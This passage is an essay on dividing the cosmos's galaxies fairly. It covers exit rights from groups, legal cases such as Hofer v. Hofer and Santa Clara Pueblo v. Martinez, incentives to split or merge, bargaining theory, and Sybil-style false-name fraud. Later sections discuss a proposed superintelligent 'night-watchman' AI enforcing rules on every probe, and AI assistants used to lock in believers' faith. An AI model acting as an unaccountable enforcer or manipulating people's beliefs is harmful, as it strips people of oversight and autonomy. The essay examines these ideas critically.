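Suppose one of the 20 people who hold Z grew up in X's community and is still on its register. X's community has 51 members and 510 galaxies, while Z's has 19 members and 190 galaxies. She now moves to Z's community.

| | X's community | Z's community |
|---|---|---|
| Before she moves | 51 members, 10 galaxies each | 19 members, 10 each |
| She takes ten galaxies | 50 members, 10 each | 20 members, 10 each |
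| She takes nothing | 50 members, 10.2 each | 20 members, 9.5 each |

If she takes nothing with her, each person she leaves behind gains a fifth of a galaxy, so her old community has no reason to keep her happy. Each member of the community that admits her loses half a galaxy, which gives them a reason to turn her away. If she takes ten galaxies with her, nobody else gains or loses.

A portable share also helps her if she would rather stay. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that organizations pay more attention to complaints from people who might leave. Suppose she asks X's leaders to use three galaxies for Z's purposes. If she would otherwise leave with ten, they are better off agreeing, but if she would leave with none, they can ignore her. The 15 holders of Y in State A would have much more influence over its government if they could leave with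 150 of its 600 galaxies.

### Hofer v. Hofer

The Hutterites are Anabaptist Christians who live in farming colonies and own nearly everything in common. In the 1960s the Interlake Colony in Manitoba expelled several members who had turned to another church. They sued for a share of the property they had spent their lives building up. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), Canada's Supreme Court ruled that they were owed nothing because they had accepted articles under which the colony owned everything and anyone who left or was expelled gave up any claim to it. Justice Pigeon dissented because he thought freedom of religion had to include the freedom to change one's religion, which members hardly had if changing it meant losing everything they owned.

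Canadian tax law also treated members as owning none of the common property. In *Wipf v. The Queen* (1975), the Federal Court of Appeal held that Hutterites owed income tax only on the subsistence they received, not on an equal share of the colony's profits, because trustees held those profits for everyone's benefit.

Another Manitoba colony, Lakeside, later tried to evict members it had expelled. Alexi's *The colony is entitled to a call for expulsion* quotes a lower-court judge who took the earlier *Hofer* ruling to mean that people also lose the right to live in a colony once their membership validly ends. According to the Supreme Court of Canada, the colony's lawyers had ordered Daniel Hofer Sr. and two others to leave before the higher church court was due to hear his case. In 1992 the Supreme Court set the expulsions aside because the colony had not given proper notice. Fair procedure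 can delay an expulsion, but it doesn't provide the expelled person with anything to live on.

A colony has a better case for keeping its property than a community with galaxies would, because the colony's members bought the land and built up the farm together. A community that receives ten galaxies because a particular person exists did nothing to create them. A reasonable compromise is to let a member who leaves take her original ten galaxies, while the group keeps whatever its members have built or bought together. If the group has already settled her ten, it could give her unsettled ones of similar size and distance.

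### Does a right to leave protect people who stay?

Philosophers have argued since the early 1990s about how far a liberal society should let cultural and religious groups run their own affairs. Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, arranges the main positions by how much they demand of a group. Michael Oakeshott and John Gray ask only for basic civility, such as not murdering people or inciting hatred of outsiders. Kukathas, as he does in his archipelago model, also requires groups to let dissenters leave. Will Kymlicka wants groups to respect basic liberties and treat the sexes equally. Susan Moller Okin thinks even that isn't enough, because many sexist practices are too subtle for the law to catch.

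Kukathas has two main reasons for protecting only the right to leave. He thinks a person can lose a great deal by leaving and still be just as free to leave. He also distrusts any authority strong enough to reform every group, because it could do far more harm than any one group and has no special claim to be right about morality. This second reason is especially strong for the cosmos, where a mistaken authority might be impossible to remove.

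Okin replied in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that the people who most need to leave a group are often the least able to. Girls in many traditional groups get less schooling than boys, marry young and learn from childhood that their role is to obey. Leaders who know that a woman can't realistically leave also have less reason to listen to her. A formally equal right to leave therefore gives the most influence to members who are already in a strong position.

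In *Culture and Equality* (2001), Brian Barry classified the losses people suffer when they leave a group by their source. An excommunicated Catholic loses the sacraments, which no government can replace. She may also lose friends, who are free to choose their company. But if her employer fires her for leaving the church, the law can and should protect her. By this standard, a group should be free to shun a member who leaves, but not to keep her share of the galaxies.

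The political philosopher Leslie Green, who wrote an influential early essay on internal minorities, doubted that even a fairly easy exit would justify mistreating those who remain. Most people are born into their religion or culture and would lose part of their identity by giving it up. We don't usually excuse a government's injustices on the grounds that its citizens can emigrate, and it is hard to see why a church or a tribe should be held to a lower standard.

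Ayelet Shachar objected that exit puts the whole burden on the injured person, who has to choose between her rights and her culture. In *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001), she proposed splitting authority over a single subject between the group and the state. In family law, for instance, a religious group might decide who counts as married while the state decides how a divorcing couple divide their property. At set points, people could turn to one authority if the other had failed them.

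Her approach suits galaxies well. A community could decide its membership and doctrine, while a common registry controlled what happens to each person's share. A member could then withdraw her galaxies and still attend services, which is much less drastic than leaving. The community might expel her in response, but she would keep the galaxies.

Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, argues that scholars have seen too few options because they overlooked how the state itself helps make women and girls vulnerable within their groups. People writing a rule for the cosmos could easily make the same mistake. If the rule registers 300 galaxies in the name of Y's leaders, it gives those leaders much of the power that dissenters would need protection from.

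Portable shares deal well with the financial cost of leaving, but do little about upbringing. They could even make things worse for some people. For example, a young woman's relatives may guard her more closely if owning ten galaxies makes her a more valuable bride. Making the share inalienable would help, since nobody could then force her to sign it over, but her relatives could still pressure her into using it as they wished.

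### Who decides who belongs

Some people want to belong to a group that won't admit them. Julia Martinez, a member of the Santa Clara Pueblo in New Mexico, married a Navajo man in 1941. Two years earlier, the Pueblo had adopted a rule that admitted the children of men who married outsiders, but not the children of women who did. According to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), her children grew up on the reservation and still lived there as adults, but couldn't vote in tribal elections or hold secular office. They would also have no right to stay after she died, or to inherit her home or her interest in the communal land.

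Martinez and her daughter Audrey sued under a 1968 law that requires tribes to give everyone in their jurisdiction equal protection. The trial judge ruled for the Pueblo, reasoning that a court that overrode a tribe's membership decisions would "destroy cultural identity under the guise of saving it." An appeals court disagreed, partly because the rule was fairly new and was a poor guide to who was culturally a Santa Claran. The Supreme Court held that the tribe was immune from such suits, and that Congress had deliberately let federal courts enforce the 1968 law only by reviewing detentions. Other complaints had to go to the tribe's own institutions, so the Court never decided whether the rule was fair.

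The Pueblo's members voted to change the rule in 2012, 73 years after adopting it. Defenders of tribal self-government can point out that the community corrected itself without outsiders forcing it to, which matters to a people with good reason to distrust federal officials. But by then Julia Martinez's children were old or dead. A right to leave would not have helped them, because they wanted to stay.

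The case was hard because membership decided both who counted as a Santa Claran and who could live on and inherit the land. A rule for galaxies can separate the two by giving every person a share regardless of membership. A community could then refuse someone for any reason without making her poorer. If shares reach people only through communities, every membership dispute is also a property dispute, and an outside court has to be able to hear it.

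### Children

Children can't leave a group on their own, and they never agreed to join it. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after eighth grade. Justice Douglas, dissenting in part, complained that the court had considered the parents' beliefs without asking what the children wanted. He wrote that a child who might want to be a pianist or an astronaut would have to break with Amish tradition, and that the parents' decision could permanently keep the child from that life.

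Removing children from a group can go badly too. In April 2008 Texas took more than 400 children from a polygamist sect's ranch after a call that was probably a hoax. Many of the mothers wanted to stay in the sect and have their children back, and within two months the state's supreme court ruled that officials had lacked sufficient grounds to remove all the children.

A good default can avoid some of this. The lock on children's shares should also stop parents from committing those shares to a community. When the lock ends, the share should stay in the child's own name until she decides otherwise, ideally after a private conversation with someone outside the community. Someone raised to believe that leaving is unthinkable will usually stay, but she would at least have to choose to hand over her share, and refusing to do that is easier than getting the share back later.

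### When leavers can ruin a group

Portable shares also carry risks for the group. The economist Ran Abramitzky studied the Israeli kibbutzim, which traditionally shared income equally and gave members who left little of the common property. He found that more educated and skilled members were more likely to leave. Wealthier kibbutzim, whose members had more to lose by leaving, kept equal sharing longer after a debt crisis in the 1980s. Common property that nobody could withdraw had helped hold the communities together.

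When members contribute unequal amounts, a rich member can gain too much power by threatening to leave. Suppose one of Y's 30 members has bought 90 extra galaxies and put them in the pool, which now has 390. If she can withdraw all 100 of her galaxies at will, she can threaten to remove about a quarter of the community's resources whenever she loses a vote. Limiting the guaranteed right of withdrawal to her original ten solves this. The contract she signed when she contributed the other 90 would determine what happens to them.

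If many members leave, they can cause something like a bank run. Suppose Y starts with 30 members and 300 galaxies, and uses up 100 of the galaxies on an indivisible archive. If every leaver may take ten galaxies, the first 20 to leave will take the remaining 200, and the last ten members will have only the archive. Anyone who fears that others will leave therefore has a reason to leave first. But if each leaver takes an equal share of what is left, everyone gets 6⅔ galaxies, whether they leave first or last.

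That would still let a majority spend a dissenter's share before she can withdraw it. A notice period before any large, irreversible project would give members who object time to leave with the full ten.

### Leaving a state

States control territory, so leaving one usually means moving out of its territory. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights says that everyone may leave any country, but it does not require any other country to let them settle. Suppose one of the 15 holders of Y in State A moves to State B. If she brings no galaxies with her, the share of each resident of B falls from ten galaxies to about 9.7, which gives them a reason to keep her out.

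In the 1930s, Nazi Germany pressed Jews to emigrate while taking most of what they owned, through a flight tax and very unfavorable exchange rates. By September 1939, emigrants who exchanged their remaining money lost 96% of its value. Many countries refused to admit people who would arrive with nothing.

But portable shares would give a bad government a reason to lock people in. East Germany lost roughly 3 million people before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and it later charged West Germany more than 3 billion marks for releasing about 33,000 political prisoners. A government that lost 2.5 galaxies with every emigrant might guard its border even more closely.

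One way around this is to let residents transfer their shares without emigrating. Each person could secretly tell an international registry which holder should have her share, and could change her choice later. The registry would publish only totals, so officials couldn't easily punish people for their choices. A state also couldn't keep its residents' shares by closing its border. But this would make state shares much more like personal ones, and many governments would resist it.

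Secession lets a whole region leave together, but international law gives few groups a right to secede. In 1998 Canada's Supreme Court advised that Quebec could not secede unilaterally, but that a clear vote for independence would oblige the rest of the country to negotiate. Even a generous right to secede would help only dissenters who live close together. If a region of 15 people who hold Y and five who hold X left State A, it would take 200 galaxies, and the five would become the new minority.

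### Autocracies as holders

Under some plans, the United States and China would develop advanced AI together, and each country would then do as it likes with its part of the universe. If China's part were proportional to its population, it would hold about 3.5 billion of Ord's 20 billion galaxies. A worry raised in August 2026 is that a dictator could then have permanent power over perhaps 10⁵² future people. Even if their lives were good on the whole, it seems deeply wrong to put them all under one unaccountable ruler before they are born.

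The problem extends beyond China. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, classed the governments of about 72% of the world's people as autocracies in 2024, including India's, which many others would call a flawed democracy. On V-Dem's count, giving states shares by population would give autocratic governments more than 14 billion galaxies.

But there are reasons not to leave autocracies out. Dictators may have little interest in distant galaxies, and might leave most of them empty or use them for harmless monuments. A government that expects to lose its independence or its share has a reason to race for AGI itself. Forethought suggests a multilateral AGI project, or a larger role for non-US democracies in the chip supply chain, but warns that many such measures could make an arms race worse. Democracies can also turn autocratic, so concentrating power in today's democracies would be risky.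 And excluding autocracies would deprive more than half of humanity of a share because of governments that most of them never chose.

Giving the shares to persons is better in principle, but a government that can imprison its citizens can also tell them what to do with their galaxies. It may be more useful to attach conditions to each galaxy that apply whoever holds it. For example, people born there could have a right to leave and to receive enough resources to live on. A ruler would then have power only over those who stayed, which is far from ideal but much better than owning a population.

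### Distance

At Ord's density, galaxies are about 10 million light years apart on average. Someone born in a galaxy that belongs entirely to a regime she hates would therefore get little use from owning ten galaxies elsewhere.

A portable share would be more practical if it were close to home. Every holder could be required to keep one star in a thousand empty for people who want to leave. In a region with as many stars as the Sun's neighborhood, the nearest reserved star would typically be a few dozen light years away. Holders would give up 0.1% of their resources, and the journey would be shortened by a factor of more than 100,000. A single star can support an enormous population, so those who left would have plenty of room.

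Outside help would reach a distant dissenter far too late, so any protection has to be in place before she needs it. Forethought notes that historical empires held together with message delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship took from England to Australia. A call for help from Andromeda would take 2.5 million years to reach the Milky Way, and rescuers would need at least as long to get there.

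### Machines that keep people faithful

Most of the philosophers' debate assumes that some members will eventually want to leave, but AI may change that. Readers argued about this in July 2026 under the AI Futures Project's announcement of AI 2040. One side worried little about dogmatic settlers, because it thought they were unlikely to keep the same dogma for more than a few hundred or a couple of thousand years. The scenario already bans slavery and torture, and might add exit rights. A ban on brainwashing would be harder to define, but without brainwashing, the first settlers' beliefs would matter little compared with trillions of years of cultural change.

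Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety for many years, asked what would stop people from using AI to lock in their beliefs. A believer could tell an obedient assistant to keep him faithful. Among billions of religious people, somebody is bound to try it, and others would copy him to prove their devotion, without anyone having to plan it. Another reader expected such lock-in to be the norm, especially in groups that already discourage members from entering situations where they might question their faith.

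The reply was that few people would be both orthodox enough to want this and farsighted enough to arrange it before they settled space, so it would affect only a small part of the cosmos. Even these people would probably create much that is good and beautiful over a billion years. A global rule could also forbid people from permanently committing themselves if they don't understand what they are giving up.

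Dai's argument is stronger. The Hutterites began sharing their goods in 1528 and still do so, with some long interruptions, all without needing AI. An AI assistant that answers every doubt as it arises could plausibly work much better than a preacher. People can also adopt the practice at any time after settlement, not only before it.

A machine that could make members willing to accept a group's authority would undermine Kukathas's position in particular, because he bases that authority on their willingness to go along with it. The machine could make any authority look legitimate by ensuring that members who were free to leave never wanted to.

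A partial remedy is to make such instructions expire. For example, an adult could ask an assistant to keep her faithful for ten years, but it would then have to stop for a while before she could renew. Nobody should be able to give the instruction for someone else. In a discussion under *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, its author suggested that forcing one's descendants to share one's values could itself violate universal rights. Such force is hard to distinguish from an ordinary religious upbringing, which also tries to pass on values and often succeeds.

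One of the readers also questioned whether "live and let live" is such a good policy. The American withdrawal from Afghanistan was terrible for the country's women. Toleration between groups can keep the peace but leave people inside those groups unprotected.

### A night-watchman on every probe

Somebody would have to enforce these rights in every settlement. Forethought proposes putting a night-watchman AI on every probe because enforcement is difficult at a distance. Suppose Earl on Earth agrees to run minds in a state of bliss for Andy in Andromeda, and Andy agrees to run copies of Earl in return. If Andy cheats, Earl will not find out for about 2 million years, and Andy will have enjoyed Earl's side of the deal all that time. Punishing Andy afterwards is no use, so violations have to be prevented locally.

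The watchman would be superintelligent and powerful enough to overcome any opposition in its colony. It would watch industrial growth and any new superintelligent AI, and stop probes from leaving without a copy of the watchman. Its universal code would be short: respect property, don't destroy the universe, and don't create astronomical suffering. It could also enforce contracts between distant settlements, and perhaps collect taxes. Legitimate authorities could send it updates as long as messages reached it.

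The watchman would have to be almost perfectly reliable, with an expected number of failures well below one across all settlements and all time. Timing matters too, because a watchman sent later might never catch up with the first colonists, or might find them too strong.

Forethought is frank about the drawbacks.

- The code could lock in a mistake. If it is too broad or too hard to change, it may block moral progress, and if it is too easy to change, somebody will abuse it.
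- Identical watchmen could all share one flaw. Building them in different ways would reduce that danger but make it likelier that at least one of them fails.
- Surveillance would be extensive, possibly covering every large industrial site. Forethought would probably oppose the whole idea without strong guarantees that the watchmen could enforce nothing beyond the narrow code.

The sketched code includes no right to leave a group, and otherwise lets inhabitants govern themselves. Some exit rights would be easy to add. A watchman that protects property could transfer a leaver's share to her name, and one that enforces contracts could enforce a pool's withdrawal terms. The watchman already controls which ships depart, so it could also guarantee her passage to a refuge star. But if somebody corrupted its rules, it could use the same power to stop anyone from leaving.

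For a digital person, leaving would mean having her file sent elsewhere and the original deleted or released, because her group might otherwise keep a copy running against her will. Forethought already expects the watchman to audit how people use computing power, so the watchman could in principle check for such copies, although it would have to inspect individual minds closely.

It would be much harder to make sure that people know they can leave and aren't afraid to. Forethought hopes that watching large-scale industry will be enough, without tracking every individual. But that wouldn't reveal a father threatening his daughter. To protect her, the watchman would have to talk to her alone from time to time, which many families would consider an intolerable intrusion. To detect an AI that quietly steers her away from doubt, it would have to read her conversations and judge which kinds of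 persuasion are legitimate. This goes far beyond a narrow code, and a mistaken judgment would apply in every galaxy at once.

A reasonable minimum is therefore a right to withdraw one's share, a right to passage, a nearby refuge, and one private conversation at adulthood in which the watchman explains all of this. Anything more ambitious would need testing first. The exit rules would have to stay in force even after galaxies have drifted out of contact. Forethought suggests that the watchmen might switch themselves off at that point, since a disaster in one galaxy could no longer spread to the others. That makes sense for weapons control, but dissenters would lose their protection just when nobody else could ever reach them.

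In a comment on Forethought's proposal, one reader suggested raising everyone's resources tenfold at a time and checking the results before each new step. People would reach their full share of the Sun's output after about seven more steps. Rules for leaving a group could be tested the same way. Inside the solar system, a call for help takes hours to arrive, and people can still fix a rule that leaves someone trapped.

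## Gaming the rule by splitting, merging and copying

Under equal shares per community, the 20 people who hold Z could get half the cosmos by splitting into two groups of ten over some point of doctrine. There would then be four communities with 250 galaxies each, and the Z camp would have 500 instead of 333⅓. X and Y would soon split too. With no limit on splitting, the process ends with 100 communities of one person each. X then gets 500 galaxies, Y 300 and Z 200, so after a lot of wasted effort, a rule meant to treat communities equally gives equal shares to persons.

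A minimum size stops the splitting earlier, but then the totals depend on how neatly each group divides by the minimum.

| Minimum size | Communities formed by X, Y and Z | Galaxies for X, Y and Z |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5, 3, 2 | 500, 300, 200 |
| 15 | 3, 2, 1 | 500, 333, 167 |
| 20 | 2, 1, 1 | 500, 250, 250 |
| 25 | 2, 1, 0 | 667, 333, 0 |

### Why shares must follow head count

Suppose the total population is fixed and a group of *n* people receives *f*(*n*) galaxies, whatever they believe. If *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*) is larger than *f*(*a* + *b*), a group of *a* + *b* people gains by splitting. If it is smaller, two groups of *a* and *b* people gain by merging. So if neither is ever to pay,

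*f*(*a* + *b*) = *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*)

Two people therefore get 2*f*(1), three get *f*(2) + *f*(1) = 3*f*(1), and *n* people get *n* × *f*(1), so only shares proportional to head count pass the test. Since 100 people share 1,000 galaxies, *f*(1) is 10 and each person gets 10 galaxies.

This short proof assumes that a group's share depends only on its own size. Under equal shares per community, it also depends on how many other communities there are. Economists have proved a more general result for claims problems, such as dividing a bankrupt firm's assets among creditors it can't pay in full. In 1982 Barry O'Neill proved that, given some further conditions such as continuity, only proportional division makes it pointless for creditors to pool their claims or spread them among invented creditors. Youngsub Chun and María Angeles de Frutos later showed that several of the conditions were unnecessary.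 *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations* (Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai, 2005) needs only three conditions when there are at least three potential claimants: the rule hands out everything, nobody receives a negative amount, and claimants can't gain by merging two into one or splitting one into two.

To sketch the general proof, suppose the 70 people outside Y merge into one group. Their total can't change, because otherwise they could gain by either merging or splitting. The rule allocates all 1,000 galaxies, so Y's total can't change either. Y's share therefore doesn't depend on how everyone else is organized, and the short proof applies.

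Other common rules reward either splitting or merging. Suppose a firm owes two creditors 2 units each but has only 2 to pay out. Each gets 1 whether the rule equalizes what creditors receive (equal awards) or what they lose (equal losses). If one of them poses as two creditors with claims of 1 each, equal awards would give the pair 1⅓ in total, so splitting pays. Equal losses would give the pair only ⅔, so two real creditors with claims of 1 each would gain by merging. *Bi-Compositional Division Rules* (2026) uses small cases like these to show which rules resist merging and which resist splitting. Like equal awards, a cap on the size of any holding rewards splitting, because a rich buyer can get around it by buying through friends. A rule that ignored each community's first five members, to discourage tiny groups, would reward merging.

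The poverty adjustment considered for states has the same weakness. With η at 1, State A's 60 people and average income of $40,000 gave it a weight of 1.5 out of 4, or 375 galaxies. Suppose half its residents average $60,000 and the other half $20,000. As separate states they would have weights of 0.5 and 1.5, and their combined 2 out of a new total of 4.5 would give them 444 galaxies. Ju and colleagues allow a rule to count several things at once, such as population and money contributed, as long as it rewards each in proportion. But when two regions merge, their average income isn't the sum of the two averages, so no formula based on it can be safe from splitting and merging.

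Negotiators may like the compromise of giving every state a fixed grant and dividing the rest by population, but it is safe from gaming only when the list of holders is closed. If each state gets 100 galaxies and they divide the other 700 by population, A has 520, B 310 and C 170. Ju and colleagues show that nobody can gain under such a rule by moving people between existing holders. But if A becomes two states, they collect two grants and hold 560 galaxies between them.

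Rounding can also reward splitting. At 2.5 galaxies per person, a registry that rounded up to whole galaxies would give two people three each if they registered separately, but only five in total if they registered together. Ju and colleagues find that no rule meets all their conditions if awards must be whole units. A registry could avoid this problem by dividing galaxies, since each contains so many stars.

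### Bargaining instead of a formula

Governments might negotiate instead of adopting a formula. With three parties, the Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of their gains. If each party gets nothing without a deal and wants as many galaxies as possible, the product is largest when X, Y and Z get 333⅓ galaxies each. The number of members in each party makes no difference, because any party can block the deal.

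Suppose Y and Z now send a single delegation. There are only two parties left, so each gets 500, and Y and Z end up with 250 apiece. By joining forces they have each gone from a third of the total to a quarter. The economist John Harsanyi described this in 1977, and economists call it the joint-bargaining paradox. Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox*, accept it as a real consequence of treating a coalition as one player. In their solution, as Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007), in *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure*, write it, each member's gain has an exponent of one divided by the size of the group. If Y, Z and X receive *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ galaxies, that means maximizing

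*x*₁^½ × *x*₂^½ × *x*₃

Each member's fraction is then 1 ÷ (number of groups × members in the group), or 1 ÷ (2 × 2) for Y and Z.

The usual explanation is that Y and Z have exchanged two "rights to talk" for one. If the merged delegation needed separate approval from Y and Z to sign anything, each would keep its veto, and they might lose nothing by merging.

Merging often helps when a deal doesn't need everyone's consent. Suppose X, Y and Z can share 1,000 galaxies if all three agree, but X can also team up with either Y or Z to take 600 and leave the other with none. Y and Z can't take any without X, so X can play them off against each other. The Shapley value, a standard estimate of what each party can expect, averages what that party adds over every order in which the three could join. It gives X about 533 galaxies and the others about 233 each. If Y and Z merge, X can no longer play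 them off, and the split is 500 for X and 250 each for Y and Z. Workers form unions for much the same reason.

Whether parties gain by merging also depends on what they can produce together without the others. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, gives an example in which two players who can produce 2.5 units together each raise their payoff from about 1.22 to 1.25 by bargaining as one. If poor information limits them to 2 units, merging lowers each player's payoff from 1.135 to 1.125.

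A merged party may also gain by dealing with several opponents at once. In *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, Chae and Heidhues studied cable companies that negotiate with broadcasters in separate local markets. A company that operates in two markets can count on income from one if talks fail in the other, and its owners share the risk of failure, so it can bargain harder. But Ray and Vohra (2025) write that economists still lack a widely applicable account of how a group divides a surplus when smaller coalitions can act alone.

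Some solutions avoid the paradox by giving larger groups more weight. In *Bargaining among groups*, Chae and Moulin (2010) use a few general conditions to derive a family of solutions in which a group's bargaining power is proportional to its size raised to a constant power, α. The table shows how X, Y and Z would fare if everyone's consent were needed.

| α | X (50 people) | Y (30) | Z (20) | Y and Z before merging | Y and Z after merging |
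|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 333 | 333 | 333 | 667 | 500 |
| ½ | 415 | 322 | 263 | 585 | 500 |
| 1 | 500 | 300 | 200 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 658 | 237 | 105 | 342 | 500 |

After merging, Y and Z are as large as X and always get half. Merging changes their combined share unless α is 1, so bargaining also leads back to head count.

Vidal-Puga reaches a similar result by changing the negotiating procedure. In his version, a group's chance of making the next proposal is proportional to its size, so people keep their right to talk when they join. The published version, Vidal-Puga (2012), shows that the paradox then disappears in convex games, where a newcomer adds at least as much to a large coalition as to a small one. But the new procedure can also be gamed. Suppose two players must agree on how to divide one unit, and a third person has nothing to contribute. If that person joins one of the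 players, the pair gets two-thirds instead of a half. Vidal-Puga defends this by arguing that even such a person may have some bargaining power. A drafter should worry about it, because it rewards groups for recruiting people who contribute nothing.

### False names

Under proportional shares, groups gain nothing by splitting or merging, but each extra member increases a group's share. If Y's community invents ten members, it has 40 out of 110 and receives 364 galaxies instead of 300. Computer scientists call a rule false-name-proof if nobody can gain by taking part under several identities.

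Many well-known rules fail this test, including some that don't allocate by headcount. Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara showed in 2004 that bidders can exploit the Vickrey auction by using several names, although it otherwise gives them every reason to be honest. In this auction, winners pay only for the loss they impose on others. Suppose two galaxies are for sale, Ben would pay 100 for the pair, and a rival bids 80 for the pair. Ben wins and pays 80. But if he bids under two names, each offering 80 for a different galaxy, both names win and neither pays anything. If either name were removed, the best remaining bid would be 80, the same as the other name's winning bid, so neither name appears to impose a loss on anyone else.

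For equal shares, it is easy to see how bad the problem is. Let *s*(*n*) be what each name receives when *n* names are on the register. An extra name must never pay, so two shares among *n* + 1 names can't be worth more than one share among *n*:

2 × *s*(*n* + 1) ≤ *s*(*n*)

Each new name must therefore cut everybody's share at least in half. If one person would get all 1,000 galaxies, ten people could get at most 1,000 ÷ 2⁹, or about two galaxies each, and at least 980 would go to nobody. With 100 people, the rule could hand out less than a trillionth of one star in total. In 2008, Vincent Conitzer found a similar problem in voting. A voting rule that treats all options alike and resists false names can hardly respond to votes unless voters are unanimous. A useful rule therefore needs a way to check that each name belongs to a different person.

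John Douceur's paper "The Sybil Attack" (2002) explains why the checking can't be left to the participants. Without a central authority to vouch for identities, someone with enough computers can nearly always pass as many people. A registry for galaxies would need such an authority, and a dishonest authority could invent people itself.

### Dates, copies and proof of personhood

A fixed registration date stops people from gaining shares by having children or copying themselves afterwards. The date should already have passed when the rule is announced. In May 2004 Australia announced a payment of A$3,000 for babies born from July 1, and the economists Joshua Gans and Andrew Leigh estimated that parents delayed more than 1,000 births to qualify. Several galaxies would be a much stronger incentive, and people could copy digital minds in minutes.

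A past date gives people a reason to forge old records or keep dead people registered. In 2010 Japan's justice ministry found that family registers still listed more than 230,000 centenarians whom nobody could locate. The registry will need witnesses and appeals for late claims, and should give nothing to a claimant who never appears.

If digital minds do get shares, the obvious precaution is to count all copies of one mind as a single claimant. This works well at first but less well after a century, when two copies may have different jobs, friends and beliefs. If the rule then counts them as two people, copying eventually yields extra shares. If the rule requires copies to differ by some minimum amount before they count separately, people will edit their copies just enough to qualify. A series of small edits can also turn one mind into another without any single step that clearly makes a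 new person.

A safer rule lets copies divide the original's share, much as a new person's minimum endowment would come out of the creator's. Someone with ten galaxies who makes four copies could keep two and give each copy two, and two minds that merge would add their shares. This is the same condition that led to proportional shares, applied over time, and it works under any definition of a person.

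A registry can use biometrics to check whether people with bodies have registered twice. India has enrolled more than a billion people in its identity system, Aadhaar, using fingerprints and iris scans. But checking all 8 billion people for duplicates would mean comparing about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ pairs. Even if only one in a trillion comparisons wrongly matched two different people, there would be about 32 million false matches, which the registry would have to resolve by other means. The computer scientist Bryan Ford has proposed a low-tech alternative, "pseudonym parties", where everyone turns up in person at the same hour and collects one token. Nobody needs to reveal a name, because a person can't be in two places at once, though getting everyone to turn up would be a huge task. Neither method works for digital minds, which have no fingerprints or irises and can be in many places at once.

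Taking away a cheat's own share deters large frauds less than small ones. Suppose cheats who get caught lose their own ten galaxies. Registering one false name to claim another ten would still gain them galaxies on average unless the chance of getting caught is at least half. Registering nine would do so unless the chance is at least 90%, because they could gain 90 galaxies while still risking only ten. The law would need other punishments for large frauds.

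Whether claimants report honestly also depends on how much it costs to prove a claim. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) studies claimants who pay a certain rate to support each true unit they claim, and at least as high a rate for each false one. Everyone reports honestly only if a true unit never costs more to prove than it brings in, and a false one never costs less. Under proportional division, an extra unit can bring in anything from almost nothing to almost its full value, so honesty is guaranteed only if true claims cost nothing to prove and false ones cost at least the amount claimed. The rule that gives courts the most leeway allows proof to cost up to 1/*N* of the claim when there are *N* claimants, which is half for two creditors but practically nothing for 8 billion people.

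The model doesn't fit a register of persons exactly, because most people would gladly pay a small fee for ten galaxies. But some can't afford documents or travel, and others live under officials who want bribes, so the registry should pay for registration.

Even a perfect check for duplicates doesn't show who controls a share. When Worldcoin began scanning irises to give each person one digital ID, a black market soon appeared in IDs that people in poor countries had registered and sold. A value community that receives ten galaxies per member would likewise have reason to pay people to join. If members can leave with their share at any time, rival communities will bid against each other until most of the value goes to the members, which does little harm. If joining is permanent, the first recruiter to reach a poor village may get its galaxies for almost nothing. Secret and changeable declarations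 make buying members less attractive, just as secret ballots discourage vote buying, because the buyer can't check what the seller did.

### New states and old ones

Equal shares per state would encourage countries to break up. If 20 of State A's 60 residents seceded, there would be four states with 250 galaxies each. The seceding region would have 12.5 galaxies per person and the 40 people left behind would have 6.25, both up from 5.6 before the split. Both sides would gain at the expense of B and C, so a government that would normally oppose secession might quietly arrange it.

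Governments have tried to gain extra votes this way. At the 1944 talks on founding the United Nations, the Soviet Union asked for a seat for each of its 16 republics. It settled for three seats, one for itself and one each for Ukraine and Byelorussia. If UN members divided Ord's 20 billion galaxies equally, a 194th member would receive about 103 million, and each existing member would lose only about half a million. Two states that merged would lose a whole share. East and West Germany would have given up more than 100 million galaxies by reuniting in 1990.

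Somebody would have to decide which new states count. Admission to the UN requires a recommendation from the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto, and then a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly. Requiring UN admission would stop most sham states but also block some real ones, since each admission would shrink every existing member's share. States also sometimes sell recognition. In 2009, Nauru recognized Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia, while reportedly asking Russia for about $50 million in aid.

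Population weights remove the reason for sham secessions, because State A's two parts would still have 600 galaxies between them. But governments would then have a reason to exaggerate their populations. Nigeria shares out seats and some federal revenue partly by population, and it threw out the results of its 1962 and 1973 censuses after accusations of inflated counts. States might also hand out passports to foreigners or make it hard to renounce citizenship. A dual citizen should count as half a person in each country, or choose one. A single register of persons that every state can inspect would handle these problems better than 193 separate censuses.

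### Expelling members to raise payouts

A group that keeps the galaxies of anyone who leaves is instead tempted to shrink. If Y's community expelled five of its 30 members, each remaining member's share would rise from ten galaxies to twelve.

Critics say something like this has happened in Native American tribes with casinos. A 1988 law lets tribes share gambling profits among members in equal cash payments if the Interior Department approves their plan. The US Census Bureau (2025) puts the industry's recent revenue at more than $40 billion a year. A column in ICT, a Native news outlet, reports that at least 80 tribes, or 15% of those the federal government recognizes, have disenrolled members, most of them fairly recently. Several thousand people have lost their membership.

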